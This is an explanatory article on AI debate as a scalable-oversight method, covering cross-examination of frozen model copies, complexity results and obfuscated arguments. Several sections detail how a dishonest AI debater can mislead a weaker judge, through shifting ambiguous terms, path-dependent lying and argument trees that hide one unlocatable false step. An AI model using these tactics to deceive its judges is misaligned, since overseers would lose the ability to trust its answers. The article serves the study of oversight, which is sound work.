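# Why cross-examination fails when a dishonest debater cannot locate its own flaw

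## Debate between AI systems and the idea of questioning a frozen copy

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers before a judge who has less knowledge and computing ability than either of them. The judge, who may be a person or a model that imitates one, picks a winner, and that verdict determines the training reward for both debaters. Cross-examination, a later addition to the rules, lets one debater question a frozen copy of the other. The copy is saved when the other debater makes a statement and has no access to anything said afterwards. This makes it harder for a debater to reinterpret an earlier claim to suit its later argument, because the copy cannot adapt its answers to that argument.

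### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. They started from a gap in ordinary training. People can demonstrate some tasks to a system, and for others that they cannot perform, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, they can still recognise a good attempt. But in some tasks, a flaw can be too subtle for a person to tell whether the finished work is right. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of that criticism. Continuing this series of criticisms leads to debate.

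Both debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and one side's win is the other's loss. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to argue for, and the two may agree. In experiments it is more useful to assign sides, so that an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends a wrong one.

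"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute until it reaches something the judge can settle, without listing everything that bears on the choice.

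The full case for an answer is structured like a tree, with a claim at the top, subclaims that support it, further subclaims that support those, and so on down to leaves small enough for the judge to check. Nobody could read the whole tree, so the debaters choose one disputed subclaim, argue about it, then choose one of its subclaims, and continue. This recursion means the judge sees only one path from top to bottom. If a capable opponent was free to steer towards the weakest point and the leaf still held up, that is evidence for the whole tree.

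For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The rules require it to split its claim, so it says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The honest debater knows that 15 is right and challenges the 11. The dishonest debater splits again, into 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and the honest debater challenges the 5, since that range holds only 4. After about seven splits, the dispute is over a single number, perhaps 91, which the dishonest debater must call prime. The judge settles the debate by dividing 91 by 7. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty splits.

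*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to practical use. A coding system submits a large change to a program, and its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value on one input. The dispute narrows to a call to a software library, then to whether the production machine runs the version of the library that the documentation describes. The judge looks up the version without having to understand the rest of the program.

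Irving and colleagues hoped that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The dishonest debater has to defend every part of its argument, while the honest debater needs to refute only one. They called this an empirical matter for any particular setting. But in the prime-counting game, the honest debater can pick the half that contains the error at every split only because it knows the true count in each half. Similarly, in their example of a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, the critic already knows where the first mistake is and opens by pointing to it in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729.

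### What the 2018 theorem assumes

The formal support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. "Polynomial" resources grow like a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and count as manageable. "Exponential" resources grow like 2 to the power *n*, and soon exceed any real computer. Three classes of yes-or-no questions matter here:

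- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof itself may be exponentially long.
- MA contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof short enough to check in polynomial time, by a checker that may toss coins and may err with a small probability.

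MA lies inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that best play in a debate of polynomial length yields the right answer. Write *H* for the judge's final check, *q* for the question and *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the debaters' alternating statements. The side arguing "yes" wins under best play exactly when

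∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

The first debater can win if it has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further statement, and so on until the judge's check comes out in its favour. This condition can be written as a formula that alternates between "there exists" and "for all", and formulas of this kind with polynomially many alternations capture all of PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of places in the transcript the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

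Both results concern debaters with unlimited computation, and they depend heavily on this assumption. The 2018 paper describes its complexity arguments as analogies, and its authors did not expect a trainable system to handle everything in PSPACE. The best algorithm they knew of for counting the primes among all numbers of up to *n* bits took roughly 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. For large *n*, no real debater could say which half of a false count was wrong, so the honest debater in the prime-counting game would have to guess.

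### From evasive answers to frozen copies

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate using people in place of AI systems. Debaters who understood a set of tricky physics problems argued before judges who did not. *Writeup*, posted by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in early 2020, describes a series of failures and fixes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand questions, answered them with other questions, and steered the discussion away from weak parts of the argument. The team therefore made recursion a formal rule, requiring each round to narrow to one claim.

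This exposed a new problem, ambiguity. A short claim can have several meanings, and the dishonest debater could choose one after seeing which step its opponent attacked. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air and sometimes did not.

Earlier work gave some reason to think that holding a debater to its claims would help. In the only experiment in the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. The honest side won 74.4% of games when the liar could let its false label depend on how the game went, and 88.9% when the liar had to name the label at the start. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. However, the lie in that game was a single label, so the honest side never had to search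 for what was false.

Barnes at first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but gave up because the list would never end. A colleague, Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. Nobody can do this with a person, but the operator of an AI system can save its state and load it again. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes described how the idea developed.

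Copies that cannot communicate are like suspects questioned in separate rooms. By 1991, complexity theorists had shown that a weak checker who questions two powerful, untrusted parties separately can verify any "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP. Barnes and colleagues obtained the matching result for debate, showing that cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that questioning one system that the checker can rewind to an earlier state is as powerful as questioning several that cannot communicate. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes that rewinding does not erase.

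By early 2020 the theory looked better than it had in 2018, but the NEXP result, like the earlier one, assumed debaters with unlimited computation. The team had also already found a case that worried them. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pipes would differ. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference would have allowed a perpetual motion machine. But as the honest debater, Barnes could not say which step of the argument failed.

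By December 2020 this problem had become the main finding, and Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* named it the obfuscated argument. An obfuscated argument is an argument for a false conclusion that both debaters know is flawed somewhere, though neither can find the flaw with the computation it has. The argument is so large that sampling its steps will probably miss the few bad ones that make it invalid. The honest debater can say only that each step has some small chance of being wrong.

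The judge may be unable to tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. A sound argument can also be long and depend on every one of its steps, and the dishonest debater can claim that it too contains an error that nobody can locate. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one. The honest debater could help the judge decide by showing that a flaw in the sound argument would have been found if it existed. Often it cannot, because its confidence comes from long experience with similar problems and not from anything it can explain in a debate.

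Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier hope had been too optimistic. If the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those whose whole proof a debater could have written out for checking. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might be computationally out of reach. The human debates also showed that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose, in plain language, on questions of school physics.

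It is unclear how solid that last observation is. Barnes told Filan that the team had constructed a number of such arguments and judged them by eye, but had not established the effect in a robust experiment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in that work and is probably where some debates will tend to end up. The gap between debaters with unlimited and limited computation does not depend on the human debates, but estimates of how often a trained debater would exploit it do, and that early evidence is thin.

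### A liar who knows the false step and a liar who does not

Suppose the treasurer of a sports club tells the annual meeting that the club spent £9,200 this year, and shows a list of 400 entries that add up to that total. The true figure is £9,000. An auditor has seen the bank statement and knows the total is wrong, but the meeting is willing to check at most one entry.

If a treasurer named Ruth invented a £200 receipt for folding chairs, she knows which entry is false. An auditor can ask her how many chairs there were, who delivered them and where they are now. If the auditor asks several copies of Ruth the same questions, and none can hear the others, their stories will either differ or agree on a version that somebody can test by opening the storeroom.

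Suppose now that the treasurer is Owen, who copied the entries in good faith from a box of receipts, saw the bank statement afterwards, and is too embarrassed to admit that the total is off. He lies about the total but says what he believes about each entry, so a hundred frozen copies of him would give the same answers. If the auditor picks an entry at random, she has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the bad one. Bringing up the bank statement doesn't settle the matter either, because Owen can reply that it must be missing some payment, though he can't say which. The two of them each tell the meeting that the other's papers contain an error, and neither can point to it.

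Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination for an opponent like Ruth. They argued that a dishonest debater must either answer inconsistently, which the honest debater can show to the judge, or commit to one detailed argument, whose flaw the honest debater can then attack. Owen commits to every detail of his argument, but the auditor still can't tell where the flaw is.

Even access to a debater's thoughts would not reveal a flaw that the debater cannot locate. The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, and said this would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Reading Ruth's mind would reveal the chairs, but reading Owen's would reveal only that the total is false, which the auditor already knew.

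Cross-examination establishes what a debater means, but it does not by itself reveal a flaw that the debater cannot locate. This claim may be too strong. Questions might expose a contradiction that leads to the flaw even if neither debater knew where it was, or a debater's inability to answer might give the judge a reason to distrust the argument.

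## How questioning a frozen copy forces a debater to commit

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop dishonest debaters from switching between two meanings of the same claim. Such a debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, so it argues that X is true and that X implies Y. It words X ambiguously, with a weaker reading that is true but doesn't imply Y and a stronger reading that implies Y but is false. When the opponent attacks X, the debater says it meant the weaker reading, and when the opponent attacks the inference from X to Y, the debater says it meant the stronger one. Philosophers call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy.

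Recursion makes it easier for a dishonest debater to change what a term means between rounds. The judge decides only the final round, which concerns one small claim, and has little reason to check how the debater used the same words three rounds earlier. If a term had only two readings, the opponent could ask which one the debater meant. But this doesn't work when a concept takes more words to pin down than the judge has time to read, because each clarification rules out some readings and still leaves the debater at least two to choose from. The judge can't rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because an honest debater limited to a few hundred characters will be ambiguous too.

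### The iceberg and the air bubble

In the iceberg debates, the question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills exactly the space the iceberg took up below the surface.

In one debate, the dishonest side argued that the iceberg would sink lower once the air escaped, so its displacement would increase and water would spill over the edge. The iceberg does sink lower, but its displacement doesn't change. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and has a bubble of 200 cubic centimetres below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water, 700 with ice and 200 with air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are submerged. The total displacement is still 900,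 so no water spills.

So "the iceberg's displacement increases" is true if "the iceberg" means just the ice, but false if it means the ice and the air, which is the only reading that supports the conclusion. "Displacement" could also include the air the iceberg pushes aside as well as the water, and "weight" could mean either mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air.

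Without cross-examination, the honest debater had to explain to the judge in a short objection that the opponent had first used the phrase to mean the total displacement and was now defending a claim about the ice alone. This worked only some of the time, and the team expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume.

With cross-examination, the honest debater puts a question to a copy saved just after the other side made its argument. Does "the iceberg's displacement" mean the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice? The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot tell which answer will be more useful. Barnes and colleagues worked through the possible replies:

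- If the copies usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference. More ice is under water, but the air that used to be there has gone, so nothing follows about the total and the water need not spill.
- If they usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim about sinking. The air does not sink lower, since it escapes, and the total displacement does not change.
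- If they refuse to answer, or reply that neither option is right, the honest debater rewords the question to meet the complaint. If the copies still avoid answering, it shows the exchange to the judge as evidence that the other side is being unhelpful.

### The rules of 2020

Under the team's rules, published in early 2020, a debate runs in rounds. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, using two to four claims and at most 250 characters per argument. They then raise objections to each other's arguments, again within 250 characters. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round takes up one of the challenged objections. The team let the dishonest debater choose which one so that the test would not be too easy.

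Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask a question of at most 200 characters about any earlier claim, objection or answer. A copy of whoever wrote that text, in the state it was in directly after writing it, replies in at most 200 characters. The question and reply go into the transcript in place of the argument, with a label showing whose copy answered. If the reply is vague, the questioner can go back to the copy that gave it and ask what it meant.

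The questioner may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which reply to show. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes something from it.

A debate about prime numbers in the same write-up shows how the rules work. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to its claim that there are five up to 10, when there are four, and then to its claim that two of these lie "between 5 and 10", which could include 5 or exclude it. If 5 is included, the count of two is right (5 and 7), but the debater has counted 5 twice, since it is also one of the primes up to 5. If 5 is excluded, nothing is counted twice, but the only prime in the range is 7. The honest debater asks the copy to define the phrase using inequalities, and the copy replies that it means greater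 than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater now knows to challenge the count of two rather than allege double counting, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

The judge must also assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater caught in a lie therefore loses, however good the rest of its case looks, and any claim both debaters accept counts as true. This makes a contradiction decisive, whereas a judge who weighed the overall strength of both cases might treat it as a slip.

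During training, both debaters may lie, so the assumption that one is honest will often be false. Barnes and colleagues argued that this does not change the best strategy, as long as honesty beats every form of dishonesty in a debate. But they noted that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no credit for becoming somewhat less dishonest, so training may struggle to move debaters from dishonesty to honesty.

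### Commit or contradict

In the interview with Filan (2021), Barnes defined a statement's meaning as whatever the debater would have said it meant if asked immediately after writing it. This excludes explanations the debater gives later, once it knows what happened next.

A debater that relies on shifting meanings has to commit or contradict itself. If it settles on one meaning, the opponent can plan around it for the rest of the debate. If it leaves the meaning open, its frozen copies have to guess it, and some will guess differently. The opponent can then ask them the same question several times and show the judge two answers that disagree.

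Debaters can also use questions to establish common ground. Before the main dispute starts, each can ask the other's copies about a range of claims and collect those that both sides accept. The judge can take these as true without spending time on them.

A debater might instead try to say nothing definite. Asked whether some claim C is true, a copy could reply that the question is badly framed and that C is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues answered that an argument has to contain specific claims. If the debater later relies on C, the opponent shows the judge the earlier reply. A debater that refuses to commit on any point has no claims from which to build an argument. The team admitted that this reasoning was loose and thought that some dishonest strategy might still break the method, probably by mixing evasion with inconsistency.

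*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, describes a version that leaves less room for evasion. It calls the problem "path-dependent lying", in which a dishonest debater asserts a proposition on one path through the argument tree and denies it on another. At any point, a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask whether a proposition is true or false. The answer carries over into the main debate, and the opponent receives a penalty for contradicting it.

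A "true" or "false" answer is harder to make vague than a 200-character reply, but it commits a debater only if the proposition is precise. A copy could call "the iceberg's displacement increases" true without revealing which meaning of "displacement" it meant. The questioner would have to notice the ambiguity first and ask instead whether the volume of ice and air below the waterline increases.

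A language model's memory of the debate is easy to erase if its only record is the text in its input. The operator can remove the earlier messages and question the same model, so there is no need to run several copies at once, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The human debates had to use substitutes for erasing memory.

### A computation too long to describe

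The iceberg example has a handful of readings, and one question is enough to choose between them. Barnes and colleagues also considered claims whose full meaning would be too long to write down. Their example is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time, according to fixed rules. The machine's state at any moment is everything on the tape, the machine's position, and the rule it is about to follow.

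Suppose the machine runs for 2ⁿ steps and the debaters disagree about how it ends. With *n* = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, and the tape may hold far more symbols than a judge could read. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the machine's state at the start, halfway point and end. The honest debater then has to say which half of the run contains a mistake.

If the states were short, the dishonest debater would write out the halfway state in full, as in the prime-counting game, and at least one of the two halves would have to be wrong. When the states are long, it can only describe the halfway state vaguely. The honest debater can still cope in the first round. It works out which halfway state really follows from the start and which one would have to come before the claimed ending. These differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit. If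 the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the claimed ending cannot follow from the halfway state, so the second half is wrong. Otherwise, the first half is wrong.

This stops working after another round or so, because the descriptions of the earlier, middle and later states are now all vague. An exponential number of full states may fit the middle description. Some of them follow from a possible reading of the earlier state, and others lead to a possible reading of the later one, even if none does both. The debater can defend whichever half is challenged, as it could with the two meanings of "iceberg", and no manageable number of clarifying questions will rule out every reading.

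Frozen copies restore the honest debater's advantage. The argument goes as follows.

1. Take copies of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the debate, and consider every question of the form "what is bit *i* of the state at time *k*?" A bit has only two possible values, so the copies must give one of them at least half the time. Call this value *S*ₖ[*i*]. For each time *k*, these bits together make up a complete state, *S*ₖ. The debater never writes the states down, but its copies would give them, bit by bit, to anyone who asked. For *n* = 100, each such question contains two numbers of at most 31 digits, which fits easily into 200 characters.

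2. The list *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂ and so on must contain a bad transition. If *S*₀ were the correct starting state, and each later state followed from the one before by the machine's rules, then the final state would be correct as well. But the debater is defending a false one. So for some *j*, the state *S*ⱼ₊₁ does not follow from *S*ⱼ. (If the list goes wrong at the very start, the honest debater can point to a bit of *S*₀ that does not match the question. If it ends in the correct state after all, it contradicts the answer that the debater is defending.)

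3. The honest debater finds *j* and steers towards it. It ignores the vague descriptions and always challenges the half that contains the bad transition. With eight steps and a bad transition from *S*₅ to *S*₆, it would challenge the stretch from 4 to 8, then from 4 to 6, then from 5 to 6. With 2 to the power *n* steps, it needs *n* splits.

4. The debaters are now arguing about one step of the machine. The content of a cell after the step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step, so the judge has very little to read. The dishonest debater has to state these few values.

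5. If it gives the values in *S*ⱼ and *S*ⱼ₊₁, the judge can see that they break the machine's rules. If it changes a value to make the step look right, it has changed at least one bit from what its own copies would say. The honest debater asks a copy from the start of the debate for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

The last step requires at least one copy to give the committed value. In the least favourable case, each copy gives it only half the time, so the probability that ten independent copies all fail to give it is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Asking ten copies therefore produces the value the honest debater needs about 99.9% of the time, and asking five does so about 97% of the time. Answering at random does not protect the dishonest debater, because the honest debater needs only one suitable reply.

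Letting the opponent pick one reply out of ten can also hurt an honest debater whose answers vary. If 5% of its copies misread a question, ten attempts will produce at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time, and the opponent can present it as a lie. A reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues raised a similar worry about questions so obscure that two honest parties would answer them differently. Showing the judge all ten replies would help, because about half or more of the copies would contradict a debater that had departed from its usual answer, while usually no more than one would contradict an honest debater with a 5% error rate, but the judge would have ten times as much to read.

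### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without frozen copies, debate can only solve problems in PSPACE. A computer can work out who wins an ordinary debate by following each possible sequence of statements to the end, then going back to try another. It has to store only the sequence it is currently following, which is no longer than one transcript, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, although the search may take a very long time.

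In an ordinary debate, a debater may contradict itself from one line to another, so the computer can choose the best reply on each line separately. This method fails with frozen copies. Because the copies answer without knowing which line they are on, a debater has to give the same answer to a given question on every line. To find the debater's best strategy, the computer must keep track of all those answers together, and there can be exponentially many.

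A colouring problem shows what the debaters can do with a frozen copy. A map has 2¹⁰⁰ countries, too many to draw, and a short program reports whether two given countries share a border. The problem is to decide whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. If it can, a list of every country's colour would prove it, but the list would be too long to write out. Problems of this kind are among the hardest in NEXP.

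In an ordinary debate, the debater arguing "yes" could choose each colour as it went along to fit those it had already named. With frozen copies, the opponent asks one copy for the colour of a country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy sees the other's question, so their answers reliably differ only if both come from a single colouring that the debater fixed in advance. If a proper colouring exists, the honest debater can use it and never give neighbours the same colour. If none exists, every fixed colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour, and an honest opponent that finds such a pair wins.

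The copies act as an exponentially long proof that nobody has to write out. The opponent can ask for any entry, and the judge reads only the few in dispute. In general, a debater defending a "yes" commits to both the proof and every step of the computation that checks it, and the search for a bad transition works as it did for the Turing machine. This is why Barnes and Christiano could say that cross-examination extended debate to any question with a suitable argument, even an exponentially large one, provided a person can follow each step.

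*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines what it means for a training method to reach a class such as NEXP. A person with limited time must be able to judge the trained system in a way that makes optimal play produce the right answer to every problem in the class. Such a result doesn't guarantee that the person can verify the answer, and they can trust the answer only if they already know that the system plays optimally.

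One reader of that post objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on such problems, so proofs about optimal play don't show whether any trainable system is safe. Another replied that such proofs are still useful, because researchers trust a learning algorithm more if they know it would find the best solution given unlimited data and computation, even though no real run has either. That is a fair defence of the theorem as a check on the rules, since a game that rewarded lying even under perfect play would be hopeless. But the theorem gives little indication of how far an actual debater falls short of optimal play, or whether the shortfall helps the honest or the dishonest side.

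### The two assumptions

One of the two assumptions behind the Turing machine argument is that each debater knows what the other knows. The honest debater has to base its choices on the states *S*ₖ from the first split onwards, and these contain far too many bits to ask about one at a time. So it must predict what the other side's copies would say. If the copies would give different answers, it must also know how often they would give each one. The iceberg debate does not need this assumption, because the honest debater can ask its one question, read the reply, and then decide what to attack.

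Barnes and colleagues justified the assumption on the grounds that the two debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that if you and your twin were racing to solve separate puzzles, you would spend all your effort on your own and learn nothing about your twin's, even if you could read each other's thoughts. The reply was that the debaters would share internal activations as well as weights, so the operator would in effect be consulting a single network twice, and whatever it had worked out for one side would be available to the other. The reply included a caveat that such details were quite uncertain, though less so than whether the general approach would work at all.

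Sharing this much knowledge also creates a problem, because a dishonest debater wants its copies to agree with one another but be unpredictable to the opponent. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose if their moves differ but cannot agree on a move in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team learns to play paper. If teammates each choose at random, they fail to match two times out of three. The researchers suspected that a debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and that training might therefore be unstable.

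The other assumption is that the honest debater can find the bad step once the argument is fixed. In the proof, it can do this because it has unlimited computation, so it checks all 2ⁿ transitions and picks one that breaks the rules.

A later rule also depends on the debater knowing where the flaw is. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were deducting a small part of a debater's score each time it chose which subclaim to pursue next. Barnes explained to Filan that a debater that knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions, because it wins the points back when it reaches the mistake. A debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds anything. However, an honest debater that has to guess where the flaw is may also keep losing points and find nothing, in which case the rule penalizes the wrong side.

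Some later work considers only computations that the honest debater could carry out itself, which guarantees that it can find the bad step. In the simplest version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater writes out the entire computation, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Finding the mistake takes the honest debater little more time than running the computation.

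The term "cross-examination" has changed meaning. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses it for a procedure in which one debater carries out a computation and the other accepts it or points to an error, and does not mention frozen copies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a cross-examiner that follows a computation bit by bit and stops it when the other side reports a wrong probability. This cross-examiner's whole task is to name the wrong step, whereas in the 2020 rules questioning only establishes what the steps are, and the honest debater has to find the wrong one by other means.

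## How to build a false argument without knowing which step is false

A dishonest debater can deliberately build an argument with a false step that neither side can locate, so the honest debater cannot attack that step. In the method Barnes and Christiano describe, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. Both claims need support, so the debater applies the same method to each, and continues for as many levels as the debate allows.

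Owen, the treasurer who knows that his total is wrong but not which of his 400 entries is false, could use this recipe at the club's meeting. He claims that the 200 entries up to the end of June are correct and add up to £4,700, and that the other 200 add £4,500, for a total of £9,200. If the total were right, the claim about June would be right too. Since one entry is false, the claim about June has an even chance of being wrong. The auditor picks a half, Owen splits it again, and after about nine splits they are arguing over a single receipt, which is almost certainly genuine.

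The subclaim must meet two further conditions. First, it must be substantive enough that wrongly assuming it would help support the answer. If the bad entry is from March, a meeting that accepts the June subtotal has already accepted the extra £200 and will find nothing wrong with the rest of the year. Second, the subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, just as any treasurer might present half-yearly subtotals.

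The odds of each branch containing the flaw need to be close to even because the honest debater will follow any suspicion it has. If it had a 90% chance of picking the bad branch at every split, it would be on the right path after ten splits about 35% of the time, compared with about 0.1% at even odds.

Under the 2020 rules, debaters assess each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims in the same argument are true. The auditor can therefore say exactly what she believes, which is that the June claim has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is true, the claim about the rest of the year must be false. But nobody can tell from this which half of the year contains the bad entry. If the debate moves to the second half and the bad entry is from March, the people in the meeting examine only genuine receipts. Barnes and Christiano argue that after many repetitions the debater is either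 defending something true or may assume so many false claims that a false conclusion follows from them easily.

### A tree with exactly one false leaf

In formal logic, the debater can make the odds exact. The expression A ⇒ F means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

Let F be a claim that both debaters know to be false. Let A be a statement that each of them thinks has a 50% chance of being true, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is even". The dishonest debater argues for F in two steps:

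- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If the digit is even, (1) is true and (2) is false. If the digit is odd, (1) is false and (2) is true, because an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false. Exactly one step is false, and the honest debater would have to work out the digit to say which.

The dishonest debater now supports each step with two more, using new statements B and C that also have even odds. It supports A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It supports A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). In every case, one of the four leaves is false and the other three are true:

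| Facts | Probability | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | 1/4 | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | 1/4 | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | 1/4 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A true, C false | 1/4 | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

In the same way, the debater can split any claim X at any depth of the tree into Z ⇒ X and (Z ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where Z is a new statement.

- If X is true, both parts are true, because an "if" statement with a true second part is always true.
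- If X is false, then Z ⇒ X is true only when Z is false, and (Z ⇒ X) ⇒ X is true only when Z is true. One part is therefore false, and Z determines which.

So a true claim never has a false claim below it, and a false claim always has exactly one directly below it. Since F is false, each level of the tree contains exactly one false claim. Every inference is valid, because Z ⇒ X and (Z ⇒ X) ⇒ X together imply X, so the honest debater cannot object to the structure of the argument.

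At depth ten, the tree has 1,024 leaves, and a random path reaches the false one with probability 1/1,024. At depth twenty, the probability is less than one in a million. The honest debater would need about 710 separate debates of depth ten to have an even chance of finding the false leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the same situation with *q* subclaims at each split, one of them false. The chance of still being on the right path is 1/*q* after one random choice and 1/*q*² after two.

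The second part, (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, limits the number of false steps. If the debater instead supported A with B and B ⇒ A, A could be true while B was false, which would put a false step under a true claim. If the debater split every claim this way, about 341 of the 1,024 leaves would be false on average, and a random path would end at one of them a third of the time. The recipe therefore requires a subclaim, such as B ⇒ A, that is true whenever the claim above it is true.

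A judge cannot check a leaf of this tree directly, because it is a statement about unknown digits of π. The honest debater can say only that the leaf has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, which gives the judge little reason to reject it. However, a judge might well be suspicious of an argument that uses digits of π to support its conclusion. The logic example proves that a debater can hide one false step among any number of true ones, but not that the argument would look honest.

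### Denying that a number has factors

A version with a real mathematical question uses factoring. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but recovering them from their product can take far longer than anyone can wait. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difference. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two secret primes, published as a factoring challenge.

In Barnes and Christiano's example, the debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. Both know that it does, because a fast test can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. If *p* is prime and *a* is a whole number from 1 to *p* − 1, then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 91 and *a* = 2, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. Brown-Cohen and colleagues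 use the Miller–Rabin test, a stronger version of this check that catches composite numbers the simple version can miss.

The honest debater argues that the test returns "composite" and supports this with a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest debater picks a number X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to lie below or above it. It then claims that no factor lies below X and that none lies above it. When the honest debater challenges one of these claims, the dishonest debater splits that range and claims that neither part contains a factor.

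The dishonest debater could also divide the whole range into many intervals and claim, for each one, that it contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that at most two of these claims are false, because the number has only two prime factors. If the debater stops at the number's square root, it needs only one false claim, because every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root.

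If the honest debater could always tell which denial was false, it could factor the number. For example, the smaller factor of 91 must lie between 2 and 9. Someone who can always pick the half that contains it chooses 6 to 9 over 2 to 5, then 6 to 7 over 8 to 9, then 7 over 6, and so finds a factor in three choices. The smaller factor of RSA-2048 is below about 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 correct choices would find it. A fast and reliable way of choosing the right half would therefore be a fast way of factoring. The dishonest debater doesn't need this ability, because it can write "there is no factor here" for any interval without calculating anything.

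The limits of factoring have moved recently. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring a 270-digit number with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. Ivezic (2026) judged in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that RSA-2048 was still out of reach for non-quantum computers. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

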